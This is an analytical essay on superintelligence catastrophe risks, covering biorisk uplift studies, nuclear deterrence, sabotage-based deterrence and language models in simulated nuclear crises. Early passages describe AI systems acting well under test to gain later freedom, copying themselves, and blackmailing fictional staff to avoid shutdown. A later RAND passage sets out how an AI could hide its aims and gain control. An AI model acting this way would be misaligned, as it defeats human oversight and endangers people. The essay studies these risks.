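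A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Anthropic and OpenAI thus publicly agree that somebody should limit the pace, but no binding agreement between laboratories exists. Amodei says voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

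## What catastrophic options could superintelligence add?

The value of slowing AI down depends partly on what the most advanced systems could eventually do. People who fear a catastrophe make three claims. A superintelligence could discover means of destruction that nobody has thought of. It could make known means cheaper, more plentiful or easier to use. And it could escape human control and become a danger itself. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence. If beginners with an AI assistant fail to grow a virus, for instance, that is some evidence about access to known weapons, but almost none about whether a superintelligence could discover new ones.

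An AI system might escape human control because developers train it on examples and feedback instead of writing down its goals, so it may end up pursuing something nobody intended. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a capable system could behave well in tests because it expected more freedom later, and could copy itself widely before anyone noticed. They cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would lose control and suffer extinction or permanent disempowerment. There is less direct evidence. Amodei reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that, in experiments, Anthropic's Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, but critics say such experiments push a model into bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training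 may contain similar traps, and he considers the danger credible but not inevitable. An escaped system would still need physical means to harm people, so shortages of skill, materials and factories would hinder it too.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the debate focuses too much on a superintelligence escaping. He worries more about the power it would give to whoever uses it. He uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. That threshold is far higher than the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of devastation. Nobody knows of such a recipe, but if one exists, a superintelligence that sped up science might quickly find what people alone would have taken centuries to find or never found.

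Useful and dangerous knowledge often come from the same source. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics, much of modern medicine and nuclear weapons. Nielsen expects a machine that is very good at working out how nature behaves to find dangerous facts close to useful ones. Developers can train it to withhold the dangerous ones, but armies, some open-source programmers and people who object to any limit on truth-seeking will want systems that hold nothing back. Removing the limits is also cheap. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars adapting an openly available model so that it gave much more help with questions about pandemic agents.

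For this reason, Nielsen argues that aligning individual systems does not remove the danger. If nine superintelligences refuse to help a terrorist and a tenth agrees, the terrorist still gets help. He goes further and calls alignment work ultimately counterproductive, because it also speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities.

Nielsen's argument is strong for a world in which many groups have unrestricted superintelligence. But a few developers might have it first. During that period, an aligned superintelligence could help build defences, and a misaligned one might cause the first disaster. Alignment could therefore be necessary even if it isn't sufficient. To show that alignment research does more harm than good, Nielsen would have to show that the lost time outweighs this benefit, and he offers no estimate.

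People still rely on intuition to judge whether any recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen disagrees with an acquaintance who thinks it extremely unlikely, and he admits that neither of them could prove their case. He compares the debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström used simple models and reached opposite conclusions. Better models and decades of observation settled that question. A recipe for ruin would be much harder to investigate safely, because the most direct evidence would be the recipe itself.

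Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that societies will go on handling dangers as they appear, using AI to help control laboratory equipment, check orders for synthetic DNA and watch the few people who want a catastrophe. He agrees that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions, but doubts that it would work after a sudden jump in what individuals can do.

One of his own examples supports the optimists. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told a writer in the 1970s that he knew a very simple way to make a bomb. His remarks prompted at least two people to draw up plausible designs, but as far as anyone knows, nobody built a bomb from them, perhaps because nobody could get the plutonium or enriched uranium.

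### Four candidate weapons

MacAskill and Moorhouse name four technologies that could become means of mass destruction if research and industry expanded rapidly. Each extends something that already exists well beyond what anyone has built.

| Technology | Established | Conjecture | Physical bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's people | A designed germ that kills most of humanity | Laboratory skill, materials and testing |
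| Drone swarms | Armies use small armed drones; researchers have flown bumblebee-sized ones | A lethal autonomous drone for every person | Batteries, factories and delivery |
| Vastly larger nuclear arsenals | The world once had nearly six times as many warheads as now | Arsenals orders of magnitude larger | Plutonium, enriched uranium and the plants that make them |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Living cells assemble complex molecules | A machine that can build almost any stable structure | Nobody has built one or knows how to |

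Pathogens worry specialists most. Some natural viruses spread as fast as measles and others kill as often as Ebola, and Nielsen thinks there is a considerable chance that one virus could combine both traits. Australian scientists once accidentally made a mousepox virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. More recently, *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times reported that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used AI to compose complete viral genomes, 16 of which became working viruses. Those viruses infect only bacteria, which researchers can grow and test in large numbers. Nobody can measure how a new virus spreads among people without people catching it, so anyone designing a human pathogen would have to rely heavily on prediction.

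MacAskill and Moorhouse write that one lethal drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so someone might build such a swarm quickly and in secret. They allow 16 cubic centimetres for each drone, but the dimensions they give, 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, come to 32. Ten billion drones, more than one per person, would therefore fill about 320,000 cubic metres, roughly a quarter more than the hangar they describe. Two such hangars would still hold them all, but making and delivering the drones would be harder than storing them. The world makes about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, so matching that output would take about eight years, and each drone would need motors and a weapon as well as a chip. Very small batteries also run down quickly, so somebody would have to bring the drones close to nearly everyone on Earth.

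Drones might be more dangerous as a means of control than of massacre. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. Amodei fears that an automated army, together with AI that reads everyone's messages, would remove that limit, and he worries substantially more about people seizing power this way than about terrorism. The worst case is a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Governments already use AI for surveillance, but the idea that a regime could make itself permanent is conjecture, especially while rival states have similar technology.

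Nuclear arsenals today are smaller than industry could support. In 1986, a much smaller world economy supported many more warheads, and governments later chose to reduce the number. To build far more than the 1986 peak, governments would have to want the weapons, and would need mines, reactors and enrichment plants that satellites could probably see. Superintelligence would increase the nuclear danger most if it frightened governments into a new arms race.

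Atomically precise manufacturing would build things by guiding individual molecules into place. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that cells already do something like this when they turn genetic instructions into proteins, so physics allows at least some forms of it. A general-purpose machine could make medicines and computer chips, but it could also make the other weapons on the list, or mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes that immune systems might not recognise. The engineer Eric Drexler set out designs for such machines in *Nanosystems* (1992). The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley objected that mechanical fingers would be too big and too sticky to place atoms freely. Cells don't settle the dispute, because they use a limited set of building blocks and mostly work in water. A superintelligence might supply a good design if that is all that's missing, but it couldn't make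 the machine work if Smalley was right about the chemistry.

Peaceful industry could also do great harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion power stations produced half as much power as the Earth receives from sunlight, the heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That output is more than 4,000 times what people use now, and energy use growing at 3 per cent a year would take nearly three centuries to reach it. The danger would become urgent only if machines that build other machines made industry grow far faster, and even then governments would have warning as temperatures rose.

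Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is mainly about rivalry between states. He expects automated research to compress decades of military progress into years, and thinks the resulting lead might overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with far better technology destroyed much of Iraq's large army and lost few soldiers. The same war shows how slowly knowledge turns into weapons, since the American stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad had first flown ten years earlier. A superintelligence could speed up design much more easily than construction, testing and training, unless robots did most of that work too.

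### People with the motive but not the skill

Amodei also worries about who could use weapons that experts already know how to make. Mass killing requires both ability and motive, and he thinks the two rarely go together. Someone who can produce a dangerous virus has probably spent years in education and has a good career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. But none of the attackers Amodei mentions used a contagious germ. He fears that AI could give the loner the abilities of a trained virologist by guiding him through each difficulty over weeks or months.

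Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants to cause mass death and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If the two are independent, about 8,000 people in the world have the motive, but on average fewer than one of them also has the skill. If AI gave the skill to one person in ten, about 800 people would have both.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that such people may not want this kind of weapon. A contagious germ might infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at chosen victims and takes months of patient work. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim says the first question about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Amodei replies that some terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and that one success would be enough. Even so, he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes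 widely possible. The attacks he has in mind could kill millions of people or more, but his argument about access does not show that anyone could cause extinction.

### What intelligence cannot supply

Many critics reply that intelligence is not the main constraint. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people confuse intelligence with power, the ability to change the world. Power also depends on money, equipment and other people's cooperation. Much knowledge comes only from experiments, which can't go faster than cells grow or patients respond to treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the AI model, at the points where an attacker has to obtain something or act in the world.

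Olvera applies this objection to biology in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. She argues that AI helps with research and planning, but most of the difficult steps are physical. If an attacker must complete seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the attacker will succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Written instructions also leave out much of what a biologist knows. As Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge*, even moving a small amount of liquid from one container to another can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right. Biologists learn such skills from a mentor and from repeated failure, much as surgeons and plumbers do.

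In Olvera's example, however, improvements to individual steps also multiply. If AI raised the chance of success to 90 per cent for three of the seven steps, the chance for the whole series would rise from 0.8 to 4.6 per cent, and if it did so for all seven, to 48 per cent. Someone who could try each step three times would finish the series 39 per cent of the time, even with a 50 per cent chance on each try. Real steps are not independent, and every extra attempt takes time and money and adds to the risk of getting caught. Olvera's argument is therefore good evidence that modest help with a few steps achieves little, but it is weaker when applied to a superintelligence that could advise on every step or run a laboratory full of robots.

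### Beginners in the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94 per cent of virologists on practical questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous answers switched off.

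The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and the judges didn't know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and learned to keep cells alive and growing about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

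So few people completed the workflow that the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

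AI makes a much bigger difference to work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But only 57 novices took part, the experts had at most half an hour per question, and nobody did any laboratory work. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that on one virology test, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent.

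The models' knowledge probably helped so little in the laboratory for two reasons. Participants in both groups of Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits Olvera's view that people learn practical skills by watching. The models also made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that they often produced plausible answers that were wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent bad advice, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reported in November 2026. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they cannot give a beginner manual skill. If bad advice caused most of the failures, the reassuring result may already be out of date. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026.

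A larger effect in the laboratory would increase the danger by a smaller proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement.

AI companies report more worrying results from their own tests, which outsiders can't fully check. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 and several later models with stricter safeguards. In January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a degree in engineering or a science other than biology through the whole process of making a biological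 weapon. OpenAI and Google also added precautions in 2025, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make such weapons. Being unable to rule out a danger is different from observing it, and companies may have commercial reasons either to advertise a model's power or to play down its risks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that any AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

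Tests of present models are only weak evidence about superintelligence. Hong's participants had to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and do the work by hand. A superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes, could plan a whole project, and might direct skilled people or robots instead of beginners. The low success rate in 2025 is therefore not an upper bound on what it could do. A high success rate would also not have shown that a recipe for ruin exists, because Hong and colleagues chose tasks that biologists already knew how to do. The trials are better evidence about constraints that will remain, such as the time cells take to grow and the need for a person or machine to handle them.

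### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025 researchers at RAND asked whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried, setting aside how likely it was to try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

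They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction, even if AI fired every warhead in the world. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. They thought it was probably possible to design a combination of pathogens that killed almost everyone it infected. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.

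Greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, though carbon dioxide itself would not. The team estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of such gases would be enough, which is less than the world's annual plastic production. Production on that scale would be hard to hide. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of a banned industrial gas, and making the planet uninhabitable would take more than 10,000 times that amount.

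According to Vermeer's team, an AI system could cause extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working after society collapsed, because some people would survive the first attack. The team thought it plausible that somebody could build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. They concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible, although they had set out to defend the view that AI couldn't be an extinction threat.

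The study covers known dangers, so it puts no limit on what an undiscovered weapon could do. In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, argues that an AI with lasting control over humanity could take as long as it liked to find the survivors, or make one part of the population kill another. The Observatory assumes that people could lose control permanently, which is disputed. But it is right to question how reassuring it is that a few isolated people might survive, since a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

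### Danger without superintelligence, defence with it

Vermeer adds that people don't need AI's help to destroy themselves. Gene editing and cheap laboratory equipment, for example, are spreading without superintelligence. When Amodei wrote in January 2026, no federal rule required American companies that make DNA to check their orders for pathogens. He cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that included the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. By November the United States had imposed new rules on DNA orders, which biosecurity experts cautiously praised, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

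If ordinary biotechnology would eventually produce the same weapons, superintelligence might only make them arrive sooner. That would still be harmful if it left less time to prepare, but AI can also speed up defences. In November 2026, the United Kingdom announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reported. Its tasks include accelerating work on medicines and vaccines and preventing AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can recognise both natural and AI-designed pathogens.

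AI companies can also block dangerous answers. Anthropic uses a second AI system to detect and stop help with biological weapons, which Amodei says accounts for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. No law required companies to keep such filters when he wrote, so a competitor could save money by removing them. Amodei is more hopeful about computer security. AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, but he considers them much less likely to kill people on the scale that biological weapons could, and he thinks defenders may be able to keep up if they invest enough.

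Biological defence is harder, because germs can spread faster than people can make and deliver vaccines. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month. A vaccine that AI designed in an afternoon would still arrive too late if the remaining steps took half a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend protection that works against unidentified germs, such as stocks of protective equipment and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. People can start putting these in place now, and AI that made them cheaper would help defenders far more than attackers.

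## Could AI upset the nuclear balance?

AI could make nuclear war more likely without anyone inventing a new weapon. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke consider drone swarms unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, because swarms still can't compete on cost with existing means of mass destruction. They see a much higher potential for catastrophe in the interaction between military AI and nuclear weapons.

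A leader has more reason to strike first when retaliation looks weaker or an enemy attack looks more likely. AI could weaken retaliation by helping an attacker find, block or intercept the other side's weapons. It could also make an enemy attack seem more likely by producing false warnings or raising fears that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

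Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive because an attacker doesn't know where they are. But a submarine makes faint noises and slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and a missile truck sometimes appears in a satellite image. AI could combine many of these weak clues, search far more images than human analysts can, and predict where a crew will go next. A government that could follow every launcher might hope to destroy them all at once, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike".

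The clues go out of date quickly. An hour after its pursuers lose contact, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in about 270 square kilometres of sea. After a day, the area is about 155,000 square kilometres. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight. The attacker therefore has to track every target continuously and correct its aim during the attack.

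It also has to succeed almost every time. The table gives the chance that no launcher survives if an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 10 survives | None of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real tracking failures are not independent. An attacker couldn't be sure until the war had begun whether its tracking system had a flaw that would spare dozens of launchers or a breakthrough that would expose them all. The table also shows why small arsenals are in more danger, which gives North Korea more reason than Russia to fear better tracking. A single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

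The side hiding its nuclear forces can use AI too. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception more than battlefield awareness. He calls it a possible "fog of war machine". Deterrence holds if decoys and false signals multiply as fast as sensors improve.

A superintelligence might discover a much better way to detect submarines, but somebody would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean. Rivals would have a good chance of noticing, and could respond with quieter submarines, new patrol routes or more launchers.

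### Intercepting or blocking the reply

Missile defence could help a country that strikes first, even if it could not stop a full attack. Suppose a country has 400 warheads and its rival can intercept four in five. If the country fires them all, 80 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys nine tenths of them, only 40 remain and 8 get through. This is why a government may see its rival's missile shield as preparation for an attack, even if the rival built it only for protection.

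AI could improve such a shield by guiding interceptors and telling warheads from decoys, but the attacker would still need near-perfect results. A shield with a 95 per cent chance of stopping each warhead has only a 13 per cent chance of stopping all 40. The retaliating country could also build more warheads and use AI to design better decoys. That would preserve deterrence but lead to an arms race.

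AI might make cyberattacks a threat to nuclear forces sooner, because they need no new sensors or interceptors. An intruder could enter the networks that carry warnings and launch orders, stay hidden, and then blank the warning screens or delay the orders at the moment of attack. If this prevented the launch of half of the 40 surviving warheads, the shield in the example would let only 4 through.

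The attacker would then be relying on three systems that nobody had tested together in a war. If it were 80 per cent confident in each, and their failures were independent, the chance that all three would work would be 51 per cent. Nuclear command networks are largely separate from the internet and have several backups. A routine software change could shut an intruder out without the intruder knowing. British submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which no hacker can alter, with instructions in case the government is destroyed.

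However, a defender who finds an intruder in its command network can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. It may respond by giving more people authority to launch, or by automating part of the process. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if it lost contact with the leadership and its sensors detected nuclear explosions. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. Such measures discourage attacks on the leadership, but they also make errors more dangerous.

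In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction, because a superpower that destroyed its enemy's ability to retaliate could start and finish a war within hours. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think this probably won't happen (80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 2026). Their view is favoured because an attacker would need near-perfect success on several fronts, at least while the lead is short enough for a rival to adapt.

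Even so, deterrence could survive and become more dangerous. Mere suspicion may lead a defender to put its missiles on higher alert, even though an attacker would need near certainty to strike safely. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, says they warn that AI could start arms races, encourage riskier postures and force leaders to respond in dangerously little time.

### Machine advice in a ten-minute decision

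An American president might have ten minutes or less to respond to a warning of attack. AI could compare satellite and radar data, estimate what the enemy intends and draw up options in seconds. War by mistake would be less likely if officials used the time saved to check the warning. But a government that expects its rival to decide faster may use the time to launch sooner.

A warning system that reports high confidence can also mislead people about how likely an attack is. Suppose a real attack happens once every 1,000 years on average, and the system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. An officer who reads "99 per cent confidence" as the chance of an attack would be badly wrong. If a crisis made a real attack a hundred times more likely, an alarm would be as likely to be real as false, and the officer would have much less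 reason to wait. Engineers can't easily test how an AI system would perform in that situation, because there has never been a large nuclear missile attack to supply real data.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive a machine-generated list of responses that omits more creative options. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. A list produced in the first hour of the Cuban missile crisis might have included the blockade, but Kennedy's advisers would have had less time to move away from air strikes.

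An essay in Foreign Affairs argues that humans must keep control of nuclear early warning until engineers can prevent problems such as hallucination, in which a language model presents false information as fact. The essay notes that the American defence department has introduced a platform of AI tools for its employees. These general office tools do not control launches, but reports written with them could reach a president's advisers.

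### Attacking an AI project before it succeeds

A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to overcome its nuclear deterrent might prefer to attack the project while it still can. Believing that waiting is worse would be reason enough, even without hatred or ambition. As a partial precedent, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 but decided against it.

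In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using this threat to keep the peace. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so none would try. Rivals might secretly corrupt a model's training or, at the extreme, physically damage the data centre. The three think the world is already approaching this condition. To make it more stable, they recommend that states tell one another how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

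MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see and threatens the attacker with ruin, whereas sabotage must happen before the rival succeeds, relies on intelligence about work in progress, and may only delay the project. If each act of sabotage set a project back by three months but took six months to prepare, the project would still advance at half speed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists repeated sabotage as an open question and adds that governments may not develop the methods in time.

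It also says that deterrence needs red lines that states can monitor and communicate clearly. One example it suggests is training a model with some advanced level of cyber ability. But a developer may not know what a model can do until after training, so a rival could learn too late that the line had been crossed. A limit on computing power would be easier to monitor, though better methods might let a developer build a dangerous model without exceeding it.

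AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the deterrence proposal understates how hard it is to observe progress towards superintelligence. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or serving customers. A government could therefore overlook a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, which would be like launching missiles on a false alarm.

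The most serious danger is escalation. Sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, became public in 2010 and did not start a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an evaluation of the proposal for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive".

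Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one using coercion. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt, noting that mutual assured destruction would once have sounded absurd too. Norms may adapt, but nuclear norms developed after everyone had seen what the weapon did at Hiroshima. Governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is near and how much power it would give. Until they agree, sabotage that one state considers a justified response could look like an unprovoked attack to the victim.

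### Language models as national leaders

Several research teams have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in simulated nuclear crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

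All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took nuclear action. In the neutral scenario, which had no prior attack, about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, or 1.2 in an average run. The figure was about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept.

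Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Sixteen games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack.

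All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. In those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a wider campaign of tactical strikes, respectively. No model made a concession, although eight of the available options were concessions or surrender.

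GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A government that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it far more restrained than it was. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other details of those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference.

The rules help explain the frequent nuclear use. The player that escalated further gained territory, and a player with enough territory won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both players chose all-out war in the same turn, so a player that launched alone could win. This removes much of the fear of retaliation that deterrence depends on. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might not come again.

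A test with no such rewards produced much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 situations, 76 of them crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about the 76 crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened nuclear use much more often, in about 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

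Both studies used GPT-5.2, so different models can't be the only reason for the contrast with Payne's results. Repetition explains some of it. If a player has a 1 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, a game with 31 decisions, about the average in Payne's tournament, has a 27 per cent chance of nuclear use. That is still far below 95 per cent, so the rules and the interaction between players probably mattered too.

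Inconsistency in an AI adviser may be as worrying as aggression. In Jensen and colleagues' test, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it sometimes chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use and at other times a non-nuclear option. A leader who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but only 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

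None of these studies can show how a real government would act on a model's advice. The models faced no consequences, and none of the three studies compared them with people playing the same game or answering the same questions, though Jensen and colleagues cite a US-China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The results are good evidence that a model's advice can depend on deadlines, wording and chance, but weak evidence about how often AI would cause a nuclear war.

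### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed themselves, in varying terms, to human control over any nuclear use. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, which together hold almost 99 per cent of the world's warheads. Israel and North Korea have not made this commitment. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together, which mattered because their governments had agreed on little else about nuclear weapons.

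A president could keep a promise of human control over the final decision and still rely on AI to identify the attack, estimate the enemy's intentions and select the options. The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022, when they promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. But they didn't specify how much time or independent evidence the humans must have.

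The pledges are also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and look inside silos, but no nuclear power is likely to let a rival examine its command software, and a government could change that software after an inspection. States could more easily agree on measures that don't require this access, such as keeping the sensors that confirm an attack separate from any AI system that reports one, and training officers to question the system's advice.

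## Has any dangerous technology been kept in few hands?

A pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control covers only the governments that make it, so it also matters how many governments have the weapons. Efforts to limit that number are the longest test of whether a dangerous technology can be kept from spreading, and the results are mixed. The United States could not keep the bomb to itself, and later attempts to limit it to five countries failed, but 81 years after Hiroshima only nine have it.

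### Spies and the Baruch Plan

More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, and most of them did not know that they were helping to build a bomb. Two of the few who did know, the Los Alamos physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, independently gave Soviet intelligence detailed descriptions of it. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. If Bostrom is right that spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

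After Hiroshima, everyone knew that a bomb was possible. British scientists had taken part in the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with allies. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put nuclear technology under international control. A new authority would own or manage all dangerous stages of nuclear work, including uranium mining and enrichment, and would inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. A United Nations commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could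 not work without Soviet consent.

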